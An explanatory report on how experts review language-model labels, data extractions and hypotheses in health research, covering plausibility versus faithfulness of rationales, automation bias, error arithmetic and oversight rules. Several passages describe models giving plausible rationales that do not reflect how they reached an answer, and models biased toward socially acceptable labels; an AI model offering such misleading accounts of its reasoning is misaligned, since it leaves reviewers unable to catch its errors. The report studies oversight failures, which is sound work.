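# Expert review of language-model explanations in health and social research

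## What experts are asked to check, and what can go wrong

Expert review of language-model output is a common safeguard in health and social research. A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from very large collections of text and generates text in response to written instructions. Researchers give the model hospital notes, police records, interview answers or published papers, and it returns a label, a figure or a suggestion, often with a few sentences of explanation. A doctor, a psychiatrist or an experienced researcher then reviews the output. When the researchers publish, they rely heavily on this review to argue that their results can be trusted.

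The reliability of an expert review depends on what material the expert had and whether anyone could have detected the mistakes from it.

### Three research uses

One use of language models is labelling records. The National Violent Death Reporting System, a database run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, covers about 270,000 suicides between 2003 and 2019. For each death, trained staff read one account from the coroner or medical examiner and one from the police. They then follow a codebook to fill in variables from a set of more than 600, such as whether the person faced eviction or had an alcohol problem. Two people check only about 5% of these entries. In *Uncovering Intervention Opportunities for Suicide Prevention with Language Model Assistants*, Ranjit, Cho and colleagues (2025) gave language models, the largest of them Llama-3-70B, both accounts and the codebook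 entry for one variable at a time. Each model wrote out a chain of reasoning and then answered yes or no.

Osian, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Automating thematic review of prevention of future deaths reports*, similarly used GPT-4.1 to identify child suicides in coroners' reports from England and Wales and sort the coroners' concerns under 23 headings. Coroners issue these reports when circumstances threaten further deaths. Wen, Assalif and colleagues (2025), in *Computer assisted verbal autopsy*, had models assign causes of death from verbal autopsies, which are accounts of deaths outside any health facility and of the symptoms that preceded them.

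The second use is extracting data from published studies for systematic reviews, which gather the studies on a question and put their main features into one table. In *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline* (2025), Simmons, Evans and colleagues at the UK Health Security Agency wrote a prompt for each column and ran the prompts on Llama-3-70B. One prompt was "What was the control group used in the study?", and for a trial of daily Covid testing in schools the expected entry was that contacts of positive cases isolated themselves for ten days. Some tables are much wider. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* (2026), Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro for 48 items from every study of a knee operation in children. For most such items, the right answer is somewhere in the paper.

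When a model proposes new hypotheses, reviewers have no known correct answers to check them against. Vossler, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hypothesis Generation for Hospital Quality Improvement*, searched patient charts at a San Francisco hospital for avoidable reasons why people stayed too long or came back within 30 days. Their system, which used Claude Opus 4.5 in its final version, proposed reasons for each patient, and clinicians rated them on a five-point scale. The hospital's earlier analyses by hand had taken roughly 100 person-hours for 25 patients. In *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models*, a model working from synthetic patient letters proposed that a particular second mutation raises the risk of severe colon inflammation in patients receiving immunotherapy for one kind of lung cancer. The evaluation covered each hypothesis's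 justification, novelty and "biological plausibility", meaning how well it fits known biology.

### One death report, from text to verdict

In a record invented to illustrate the steps, a 52-year-old man dies by suicide at home. According to the coroner's account, he had lost a warehouse job in March, fallen two months behind with the rent and begun to drink more. The police also recorded an eviction notice on the kitchen table and a statement from his brother, who knew of no psychiatric diagnosis or treatment. The variable is "mental health problem", and the codebook, simplified here, allows a yes only for a diagnosis or treatment.

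The model returns "yes" with a rationale (the written explanation a model gives with an answer, label or hypothesis): "The man was under severe financial stress and was drinking more before his death, which points to an underlying mental health problem." An expert has to accept the label or change it, and the correct label under the codebook is "no".

Every fact in that rationale is true, and many sensible people would draw the same inference. The rationale is therefore highly plausible, meaning that it seems convincing to a reader. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) call an explanation plausible when it is "coherent with human reasoning and understanding", and this definition does not require the explanation to be correct. The error is also realistic. When Ranjit's team read the reasoning behind wrong labels from Llama-3-70B, they found money trouble,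 drug use and quarrels cited as evidence of mental health problems, although the real codebook does not accept them.

Plausibility also depends on the reader. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that technical terms may convince a layperson where a doctor would spot the flaw. In the invented case, psychiatric training alone might not help much, because the flaw lies in the codebook rule and a psychiatrist who doesn't have that rule in mind could well agree with the model.

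Faithfulness, a separate property, is the extent to which a rationale describes what determined the model's answer. If the job loss and the drinking did tip the label to yes, the rationale is faithful even though the label is wrong, and the expert can see the actual mistake. But the model might have returned yes for almost any suicide, because suicide and mental illness so often occur together in its training text. In that case, the sentence about money gives a plausible reason that played no part in producing the label. The expert sees the same label and rationale either way, and so cannot tell which case applies.

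When a model mislabels a record and its rationale cites financial stress, the right fix depends on whether the rationale is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model chose the label. If it is faithful, researchers can add "financial stress does not count" to the prompt and expect the same mistake to become rarer across thousands of records. If it is unfaithful, the added line may change the wording of the rationales without changing the labels.

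One could test whether the sentences about rent and drinking produced the label by deleting them and running the model again. If the label stays at yes, those sentences probably didn't produce it. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn against relying on such tests, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, and a change as small as a missing comma can alter the result. A single rerun therefore proves little, and an expert with several hundred records to check will not rerun the model at all.

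There are reasons to expect rationales to be more convincing than faithful. Models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and developers then train them further on people's ratings of their answers. Agarwal and colleagues argue that both steps favour text that resembles good reasoning. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how it reached that answer. These are reasons why rationales might mislead, not evidence of how often a given model's rationales do so in practice.

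### How a reviewer goes wrong

Psychologists studied people who supervise machines long before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from aviation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, even against contrary evidence. It can lead to over-reliance, which means accepting model output that is wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting output that is right. An expert who approves the "yes" for the man with the eviction notice, even though the brother's statement is one click away, has over-relied.

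Anchoring happens when seeing an answer shifts an expert's own judgement towards it, and it can happen even if the expert doesn't trust machines. For example, a clinician asked to rate from one to five how much a late consultation prolonged a patient's stay might say two on her own, but three if she had first seen the model's rating of four. She might still sincerely believe that she made up her own mind.

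Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an omission error as a failure to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it, and a commission error as following the aid's instruction without verifying it or despite contrary information. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) applies both terms to clinicians. From here on, this report uses them to describe the model's output rather than people's behavior, which is more convenient for reviewing text. A commission error is a mistake present in the output, such as a false label or an invented citation. An omission error is the absence of something the output should include. The wrong yes is a commission error. If the model had been listing the man's circumstances and left out the eviction notice, that would be an omission error, and the expert would see nothing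 visibly wrong in the list.

The detection rate is the share of the model's errors that a reviewer catches. Suppose a model labels 1,000 death reports and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer corrects 60 of the wrong labels, a detection rate of 60%, but also changes 20 labels that were right, which are called false corrections. The file now contains 60 errors, the 40 that the reviewer missed and the 20 new ones. A paper that reported only the 80 corrections would make the review look much better than it was.

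These calculations assume that somebody knows which 100 labels were wrong. To find out, researchers need a reference standard, the best available answers against which to score both the model and the reviewer. Osian and colleagues built theirs from the judgements of three psychiatrists who did not know the model's output or each other's first ratings, and who settled their disagreements in a meeting. Simmons and colleagues used the data table from an earlier review, which two people had extracted and checked. Existing human labels are a weaker standard when one person made them in a hurry, so Ranjit and colleagues asked a suicide-prevention specialist to relabel 300 cases without seeing either the model's label or the original one.

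Where no reference standard exists, researchers tend to report concordance, the rate at which the model's judgements and the experts' agree. Vossler and colleagues do so, but note that their figure measures whether the proposals look reasonable to clinicians, not whether the proposed causes are real. This caution deserves wider adoption, because a reviewer who approved every label without reading it would produce perfect concordance while detecting no errors.

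### Three activities that go by the name of review

Sometimes the expert reads the rationale and judges whether it makes sense. This is quick and can work, since someone who knows the codebook well may see at once that rent arrears do not count. But the expert can judge only what the model wrote. Suppose the model had answered "no", with the explanation "the record contains no diagnosis or treatment", when the coroner's account included a prescription for an antidepressant. The explanation is clear and fits the codebook rule, so an expert who read only the explanation could not find the error.

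To check the output against its source, an expert compares the model's answer with the record. An expert who reads both accounts in full will find the prescription, but one who stops after locating the sentences quoted in the rationale confirms only that the quotations are genuine, as they were in the original example. Even a thorough check can still be affected by anchoring, because the expert already knows the model's answer.

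In independent review, the expert judges the source and writes down a label before seeing the model's answer or rationale, then compares the two. The specialist and the psychiatrists in the two suicide projects worked this way. An independent expert can still be wrong, and may even make the same mistake as the model, but the model's answer will not have caused it. The drawback is that the expert has to do all the reading that the model was supposed to save.

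Systematic reviewers made a similar distinction before language models. According to *Harnessing Large‐Language Models for Efficient Data Extraction in Systematic Reviews*, the accepted method for data extraction is for two people to extract everything in duplicate, or at least for someone to verify the entries for accuracy and completeness. Duplicate extraction is independent review, while verification may only involve checking the entries against the source.

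Practical limits usually determine what experts are asked to check. The San Francisco team found full chart review impractical, so their clinicians reviewed the model's reasoning instead, along with evidence for and against each proposed factor. Showing the contrary evidence is a sensible precaution. In the death report, it would have put the brother's statement beside the unpaid rent. But the same system selects the evidence on both sides, so clinicians don't see anything it overlooked in the chart. Vossler and colleagues name anchoring and automation bias as risks they accepted to make the review feasible, and they state that their ratings do not measure what the system missed.

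### Is exploratory and population-level work low in risk?

People who defend lighter review usually argue that any one output matters little. Some proposals for clinical practice already match oversight to risk. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, for instance, recommends ordinary quality checks for tasks such as summarising a case, on the grounds that these tasks pose minimal danger to the patient. Research seems to pose even less.

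The defence of relying on expert review for hypotheses is that they are tested later. Vossler and colleagues intend their system to be used on notes from completed hospital stays, with experts checking every output before it influences priorities and no output reaching patient care. A proposed cause of long stays leads at most to a trial of a remedy, and the hospital drops the remedy if it fails. By contrast, a wrong answer from a model that recommends drug doses can injure someone the same day.

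The defence of population-level work is that individual errors matter less. A population estimate, such as a prevalence or an association, describes a group and is computed from many individual outputs. One wrong label among 10,000 barely changes a percentage, and errors that fall equally in both directions largely cancel. Also, no one uses the label given to the man in the death report to decide his treatment.

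As far as immediate harm to a patient goes, both defences seem right. They are much weaker as reasons to expect correct findings.

Later testing can catch errors of commission, where the model proposes a bad hypothesis, but not errors of omission, where it fails to propose a good one. A trial will eventually expose a bad hypothesis. But a hospital can try out only a few changes at a time, so a bad hypothesis that sounds good takes the place of a better one and uses up months of staff time. Vossler and colleagues argue that hypothesis generation matters because it shapes where teams put their effort, and they name poor planning among the most frequently cited reasons why improvement programmes fail. Trials don't correct omissions, because nobody designs a trial for a cause that is not on the list. Omissions are also the errors that an expert reading the model's rationales is worst placed to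 see.

Errors cancel out only if they fall in different directions. A model that mistakes money trouble for mental illness errs in the same direction every time, so its estimate of prevalence will be too high even with more records (the arithmetic, and how a checked sample can help, come later). Worse, the false labels will be concentrated among people who had lost jobs or homes, so an analyst would find a link between unemployment and mental illness that the model had created. Mezuk, Kalesnikava and colleagues (2021), in *Not discussed*, also raise the possibility that the narratives in the US system carry information bias related to who the dead person was. Rankings of hypotheses can be biased too. The San Francisco system counts how many charts show each factor, and Vossler and colleagues concede that it favours factors that models are good at finding in clinical notes. A cause of delay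 that staff seldom write down will rank low however common it is.

The two defences also cannot replace each other. A hypothesis still has to be tested, whereas a published prevalence often gets no further check before people act on it. Officials use the variables in the US violent-death records to identify groups at higher risk and to plan prevention programmes, including training for professionals who meet people in crisis. *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the risks of language models in public health as layered, from individuals up to society. It covers health information for the public, not the coding of records, but the idea applies to both. If thousands of men with eviction notices are recorded as psychiatric cases, money may go to clinics when help with the rent would have reached more of them.

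## What makes a review meaningful: arguments, laws and guidelines

Much of the argument about human supervision of algorithms concerns courts, welfare offices and hospitals, but a good deal of it also applies to research. An expert reviewing coded records, like a judge given a computer-generated risk score, formally makes the final decision. Whether her review is useful depends on several other factors.

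### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They argue that a person achieves this if and only if she meets four conditions. She needs causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. She needs epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation to see when something is wrong and how to fix it. She needs the self-control to choose the right action, stay focused and follow through. And she needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to do the job properly.

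In the invented death report, the expert has causal power if her "no" replaces the model's "yes" in the file that produces the published figures. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to work, such as a broken stop button. In research, an equivalent would be a comments column that nobody reads until the paper has been submitted to a journal. To have epistemic access, the expert needs both accounts, the codebook and some idea of how the model usually fails.

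Lapses in self-control could well undermine large reviews, even when the reviewers are professionals. Sterz and colleagues describe someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. A psychiatrist reading her four-hundredth record of the week has more absorbing material, but if the model works well, she will mostly agree with it. Time pressure makes the problem worse, since a reviewer with a few seconds per record can't learn enough to object.

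A reviewer can fail the condition on intentions without having bad motives. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager whose duty to correct an algorithm's unfairness conflicts with her duty to pick the candidates who look best. A researcher is in a similar position when she checks labels from a system she built and needs results by a deadline. Accountability can also backfire, because someone who has to write a report each time she overrules the system may let doubtful outputs stand. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a 2025 study based on co-design workshops, suggests that more motivating and satisfying work could make the right intentions more likely.

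Sterz and colleagues require causal power, knowledge and self-control for moral responsibility as well. On their account, a reviewer who never had access to the record bears no responsibility for missing a prescription in it. People who supervise machines seem to feel something similar. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one.

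This definition is helpful, but it depends mostly on what counts as "sufficient knowledge". A reviewer with sufficient knowledge of a false label would presumably know that it was false, and how often reviewers know this is an empirical question. Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't specify how much knowledge or power is enough, because different settings need different amounts. Researchers can therefore use the conditions to show that a planned review cannot work, but they need other evidence to show that it does.

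### Green's objection and the replies

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by algorithms, some require that a human keep discretion over the final decision, and some require "meaningful" oversight. Meaningful oversight usually means that the reviewer has the power to override the algorithm, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information without relying on the algorithm.

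Green argues from empirical evidence that people cannot reliably do any of this. Police officers in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. When judges in several American jurisdictions departed from risk scores, they often did so to detain people whom the algorithm had recommended for release. In experiments, automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system.

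Green's political complaint follows from his empirical one. If oversight doesn't work, requiring it makes a flawed system look safe. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the state's supreme court allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score called COMPAS at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it may inform only decisions the judge would have reached anyway, since it can't improve sentencing without changing some sentences.

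Oversight rules also shift blame. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics raised its limitations, the service described it as a "second opinion" that staff would review. Researchers who use language models can likewise praise a model for reading more records, more consistently, than people could, and then answer doubts about its accuracy by pointing to the people who reviewed it.

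The replies to Green limit his conclusion more than they refute it. Sterz and colleagues call the research mixed, cite cases in which operators caught a machine's errors, and argue that oversight shouldn't be dismissed before anyone has clearly defined effective oversight. Green himself mentions one favourable case, a child-welfare office in Pennsylvania where staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes.

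The word "oversight" also covers very different arrangements. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviewed 113 papers on decisions supported by language models and found 17 recurring patterns for dividing the work between person and model. When the researchers tried different patterns on real diagnostic cases, the choice of pattern could change the model's outputs and the resulting decisions. Conclusions about judges using risk scores may therefore not hold for experts using coding sheets. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions that a judge cannot look up, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, whereas an expert who doubts an extracted sample size can check it in the paper.

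Green's practical demand still stands. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, he wants it to show evidence that its particular form of human oversight works, and to submit that evidence for public review and approval. He does not want governments to abandon human oversight. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality has raised the same underlying concern in a brief on diagnostic safety, noting that keeping a human in the loop assumes reviewers are effective and consistent, which they sometimes are not.

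### An explanation helps if the reader can check the answer with it

Unlike a risk score, a sample size can be looked up, which suggests that the value of an explanation depends on whether it helps someone check the answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations produce complementary performance, meaning that a person and a machine together do better than either alone, only to the extent that they let the person verify the machine's recommendation. For a single decision, it matters much less whether the explanation faithfully describes the machine's reasoning.

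Their clearest example is a maze. A program claims that a path leads from the entrance to the exit, and a person who sees only "yes" must trust the program or solve the maze herself. If the program draws the path, she can trace it in seconds and see whether it runs through a wall. Checking the path takes much less work than solving the maze, and she doesn't need to know why the program chose it. A valid path proves the claim, but an invalid one shows only that the explanation is bad, because another path may still reach the exit.

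Fok and Weld then sorted 29 published comparisons by whether the explanations allowed this kind of check. In all five comparisons where they did, the person and machine together beat either alone. Twenty-one of the other 24 showed no such gain. In the remaining three, the team beat both, but it also did so when people saw only the recommendation and a confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were published, and most of the experiments used older predictive systems rather than today's language models.

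A label with a quoted passage is almost as easy to check as the maze. Suppose the model codes "mental health problem: yes" and quotes a line from the coroner's account that the man had been taking a prescribed antidepressant for depression. Under the simplified codebook, treatment is enough for a yes. The expert can find the line with a text search, confirm that it concerns the dead man and not his brother, and accept the label. She might still look for a contradictory statement elsewhere, but she has little else to check.

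A "no" is harder to check because no passage can show that the record contains no diagnosis and no treatment. The expert has to read both accounts in full, as she would have done without the model. Quoted passages therefore make false positives easier to catch, but finding false negatives takes about as much work as before. If reviewers check only what the quotations let them check, the remaining errors will be skewed towards false negatives.

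The quotation also helps less when the codebook calls for interpretation. Fok and Weld contrast two examples. In the first, one highlighted sentence from a trusted source settles where Einstein was born. In the second, a machine wrongly classes a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The praise is there, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. Quoting "began to drink more" as evidence of an alcohol problem seems closer to the film review example.

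Reviewers mostly can't verify a causal hypothesis. Suppose a model proposes that a late cardiology consultation prolonged a patient's hospital stay, and quotes notes showing that the ward requested the consultation on Monday and the cardiologist came on Thursday. A clinician can confirm both dates, but not that the patient would have gone home earlier if the cardiologist had come on Tuesday, because the chart records only what happened. She can sometimes refute the hypothesis, for instance if the patient was waiting for a nursing-home bed all week. So the explanation may let her reject some bad proposals, but she can't use it to establish a good one. She can only judge whether the proposal is plausible, however many genuine quotations the model supplies.

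Fok and Weld limit their claim to decisions on individual cases. They accept that faithful explanations may help people debug a model, which is how a team revising its prompt would use them.

### How much error a full review leaves

A simple calculation shows what a review has to achieve. Let e be the share of the model's outputs that are wrong and d the reviewer's detection rate. Let f be the false-correction rate, the share of right outputs that she changes to wrong ones. If she looks at every output, and puts in the right answer whenever she catches an error, then

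error left after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first term counts the errors she misses, and the second counts the errors she creates. Suppose the model is wrong 8% of the time, the reviewer catches 60% of its errors, and her false-correction rate is 1%. In 1,000 records, the model makes 80 errors, of which she fixes 48 and misses 32. She also spoils about 9 of the 920 correct labels, so the file ends with about 41 errors, or 4.1%. Roughly halving the error rate is worthwhile, but "an expert reviewed every label" tends to suggest a much lower rate than 4.1%.

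Review makes the file worse when (1 − e)f is larger than ed, that is, when more than half of the reviewer's changes are mistakes. For the same reviewer, this happens once the model's error rate falls below about 1.6%. If the model makes 10 errors in 1,000 labels, she fixes 6 of them but spoils about 10 good labels, and the error rate rises from 1% to 1.4%. She is as careful as before, but she has far more correct labels to spoil.

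A high false-correction rate can do the same damage with a weaker model. At an 8% error rate and 60% detection, review stops helping when she wrongly changes more than about 5.2% of the correct labels. That could easily happen where a codebook conflicts with professional instinct. A psychiatrist who believes financial ruin and heavy drinking amount to a mental health problem may change many correct "no" labels to "yes".

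The formula assumes that a reviewer who spots an error also fixes it. This is true for yes-or-no labels, but a reviewer who rejects the model's cause of death may replace it with another wrong cause. If only three quarters of her replacements are right, the remaining error in the original example rises from 4.1% to 5.3%. The formula also assumes that every case is reviewed. Researchers who want only a prevalence can sometimes check a random sample and correct the total, which requires a different calculation.

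### Why rare errors are harder to notice

So far d has stayed fixed while e changed, but with real people d probably changes too. In visual search, observers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

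Expertise doesn't seem to fully protect reviewers from missing rare cases. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), radiologists missed about 12% of the cancers in a set of mammograms when half of the cases were positive, and about 30% when the researchers mixed the same cases into ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare.

This is partly because people who seldom find anything become more willing to answer "nothing there", and they may also stop looking sooner. Reading a death record differs from scanning an image, so the effect may not be the same size. But research on automation supports the same conclusion. Sterz and colleagues note that automation bias is especially likely with reliable systems, since it is rational to direct attention elsewhere when the machine is nearly always right. Psychologists call the resulting habit "learned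 carelessness".

A reviewer who is more inclined to accept the model's output will also make fewer false corrections, which limits the damage. Suppose that at a 1% model error rate her detection falls to 30% and her false corrections to 0.3%. The error rate after review is then still almost exactly 1%, so reading everything has brought almost no improvement. As models improve, full review seems more likely to have this result than to do outright harm. The problem would be hard to notice from inside a project, because a low rate of corrections looks like a sign that the model is accurate.

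Reviewers may get better at catching errors if they encounter more of them. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people trained on a system's mistakes became better at spotting such mistakes later. Airports insert images of fictional weapons among the scans of real luggage, which keeps screeners alert and measures their detection rate. A research team could plant false labels among the real ones for the same reasons.

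### Relative accuracy and different mistakes

The formula does not specify how hard a reviewer should look for errors. In a reply to a trial in which doctors saw wrong answers from a language model, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) propose that the right amount of scrutiny depends on the relative accuracy of the person and the model, and on whether they make different mistakes.

Suppose a model is wrong on 80 of 1,000 yes-or-no records, and an expert working alone would be wrong on 150. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong on about 12 records. They disagree on 206, and the expert is right on only 68 of those, about a third. If she imposed her own answer every time, the file would end up with 150 errors instead of 80. But if someone settled each disagreement correctly from the source, only the 12 shared errors would remain. An expert who is less accurate than the model can therefore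 be very valuable, provided that someone checks the source when they disagree instead of simply accepting her answer.

Now suppose the expert makes all 80 of the model's mistakes and 70 more of her own. They disagree on 70 records, and the model is right on all of them. However carefully she reviews the records, she cannot remove the model's 80 errors, because she agrees with them. The psychiatrist who, like the model, mistakes poverty for illness is in this position. A data clerk who knows the codebook might catch errors that a second psychiatrist with the same habit would miss.

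Fok and Weld show that relative accuracy alone can also mislead in the other direction. They imagine a task with 1,000 possible answers and a machine that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always show whether it is right. Someone who scores 80% alone would score 82% with the machine's help, because she would accept its correct answers and ignore the rest. They define sensible reliance as following the machine when it is *expected* to do better than the person on the information available, rather than when it turns out to be right, which depends partly on luck.

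According to Medical Economics, an essay in *JAMA* argued that where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms the two combined. The 206 disagreements show that this result isn't mathematically necessary. It depends on how people tend to handle their disagreements, and the claim may well be true of busy clinicians.

This approach lacks the information it needs for hypothesis generation. Nobody can say whether a clinician or a model is more accurate about the causes of long hospital stays, or whether their errors overlap, until somebody has tested a fair number of proposals from each.

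### What current rules require

Four texts come up most often when researchers ask what they must do. They differ in legal force and in what they cover.

| Text | Status in October 2026 | Does it cover coding, extraction or hypotheses in research? | Does it demand evidence that reviewers catch errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, with the high-risk duties postponed | Seldom | No specific test; oversight must be "effective" |
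| FDA guidance on decision support | Nonbinding, January 2026 | No, unless the output guides a patient's care | No; it asks for evidence about the software |
| RAISE guidance and joint position statement | Professional guidance | Yes, for evidence synthesis | It asks for evidence about the AI tool and its use |
| ICMJE recommendations | Journal policy | Yes, for work submitted to journals that follow them | No |

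Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in this list, except fitting intentions, which have little direct equivalent. They also find that the list includes only one of many psychological biases and mentions the system's output but not its input. An expert who sees a label without the record lacks that input.

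Whether "effective" implies proof is unsettled. Sterz and colleagues expect that courts will have to define the word, because technical standards create only a presumption that a provider has complied. The same article of the Act sets a stricter rule for certain remote biometric identification systems: at least two competent people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This is closer to the independent review described earlier than anything the Act requires of an ordinary high-risk system.

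The Act exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development on AI systems before they reach the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A team that codes coroners' reports with a commercial model may not qualify for the first exemption, because the developer did not build the model solely for research. The team probably doesn't need it, because Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. The listed high-risk uses include employment, education, credit and law enforcement, but not coding old records for a prevalence estimate. The classification may be doubtful when a research tool starts to guide services. The European Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk systems are still in draft, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

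The duties are also not yet in force for these systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review explains. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

In the United States, software that advises clinicians is not regulated as a medical device if it meets four criteria. One is that a health professional can "independently review the basis" for its recommendations and so need not rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how developers can meet this criterion. It recommends that they describe in plain language the required inputs, the algorithm's logic or methods, the data behind it and the results of validation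 studies. It also recommends that the software point out missing or unexpected data for each patient.

The FDA uses "independently" differently from this report. The clinician may see the recommendation first and then examine its basis, so anchoring can have its full effect. However, the FDA does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions meets the criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. According to the National Law Review, the agency will also consider how automated the software is.

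For researchers, the important words in the criterion are "individual patient". A model that codes thousands of closed death records advises no clinician about anyone's treatment, so the criterion doesn't apply to it. Even where the criterion does apply, the FDA asks what information the clinician receives but doesn't ask the developer to show that clinicians who receive it catch wrong recommendations, an omission of the kind Green describes.

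Systematic reviewers have their own guidance on responsible AI use in evidence synthesis, known as RAISE. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health care, supported it in a 2025 position statement with the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Under the statement, reviewers remain responsible for the whole synthesis, including the decision to use AI. They should be able to show that the AI will not undermine the synthesis's methodological rigour, and they should report any use in which AI makes or suggests judgements. This requires more evidence than the other three texts do, but the evidence is still mainly about the tool and its use. A team could show that its extraction model agreed with human extractors on a set of test papers without ever measuring how many errors its own checker caught in the papers under review.

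Under the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a chatbot cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the accuracy and integrity of the work. Human authors are responsible for any material produced with AI, should review and edit it carefully, and should disclose how they used AI. The recommendations cover language-model coding and hypotheses in any paper sent to a journal that follows them, so they are the broadest of the four texts for health research. They don't specify a method or standard for reviewing, for example, 10,000 labels.

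This conflicts somewhat with the view of Sterz and colleagues that a person is not morally responsible for a mistake she had no means of seeing. The two positions are compatible only if authors are responsible for how they design the review. Authors may be unable to see a particular false label among 10,000, but they chose whether the expert would read the record or only the model's explanation of it, and how many records she would review in a day.

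## Checking a sample to correct a population estimate

Research teams often ask an expert to review only a small share of their reports, because few can pay for someone to read a whole file of 10,000. Staff of the US violent-death database similarly double-check about 5% of its entries.

Correcting only the records in the sample removes very few of the file's errors. In the earlier calculation, the model mislabels 8% of 10,000 records, and the reviewer fixes 60% of its errors but makes 1% of its correct labels wrong. If she reads every record, the error rate falls to 4.1%. If she reads only 500, she sees about 40 of the 800 errors, fixes 24 of them and makes about 5 correct labels wrong. The file still contains about 781 errors, or 7.8%. Even a perfect reviewer who read the same 500 records would lower the rate only to 7.6%.

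The same 500 records are much more useful for measuring how often the model errs and in which direction. Researchers can use those measurements to correct a published prevalence without changing the other 9,500 labels. The individual labels remain just as unreliable, so this helps only when the goal is a population estimate.

### How errors add up in a prevalence

Let p be the true share of cases in a file, for example the share of people who died by suicide and had a mental health problem under the codebook. Sensitivity, Se, is the share of true cases that the model labels yes. Specificity, Sp, is the share of the other records that it labels no. The model's yes labels come from two places: the true cases it catches, which make up p·Se of the file, and the false alarms, which make up (1 − p)(1 − Sp). So

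observed prevalence = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

Suppose that 10% of 10,000 death reports are true cases, and that a model identifies them with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. The model finds 850 of the 1,000 true cases and wrongly labels 450 of the other 9,000 reports as cases. Although 94% of its labels are correct, it counts 1,300 cases, which gives a prevalence of 13%, almost a third higher than the true figure.

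Most files contain far more non-cases than cases, so a small false-alarm rate produces more errors than a larger miss rate. Specificity would have to be about 98.3% for the errors to cancel here. The distortion grows when the condition is rarer. At a true prevalence of 2%, the same model would give an estimate of 6.6%, more than three times the true figure.

Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, shows how large such errors can be with real text. He looked for social-desirability bias in models used as annotators, meaning a tendency to give the answer that seems most acceptable instead of the one that fits the text. He ran three open models of 7 billion parameters each, small ones by current standards, on six sets of tweets that people had already labelled, with four different prompts. With a neutral prompt, the models gave these results for hate speech, which made up 43.0% of the tweets:

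| Model | Hateful tweets missed | Other tweets wrongly flagged | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 31.6% | 23.9% | 43.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 5.1% | 60.4% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.5% | 53.3% | 70.6% |

The formula reproduces all three estimates from the error rates. Zephyr's estimate is exactly right only because its misses and false alarms happen to cancel when 43% of the tweets are hateful. If it had the same error rates on a collection where 20% were hateful, its estimate would be about 33%. A team that validated the total on one collection could therefore be badly wrong on the next.

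Every combination of model and prompt underestimated the share of tweets opposing abortion by at least 13 percentage points. People had labelled 67.5% of the tweets as opposed, but Zephyr's labels gave an estimate of 27.9%, and Mistral's and Qwen's each gave 43.9%, mostly because the models labelled too many tweets as taking no position. Asking for brief reasoning before the label raised Mistral's estimate to 53.9% and lowered Qwen's to 40.7%.

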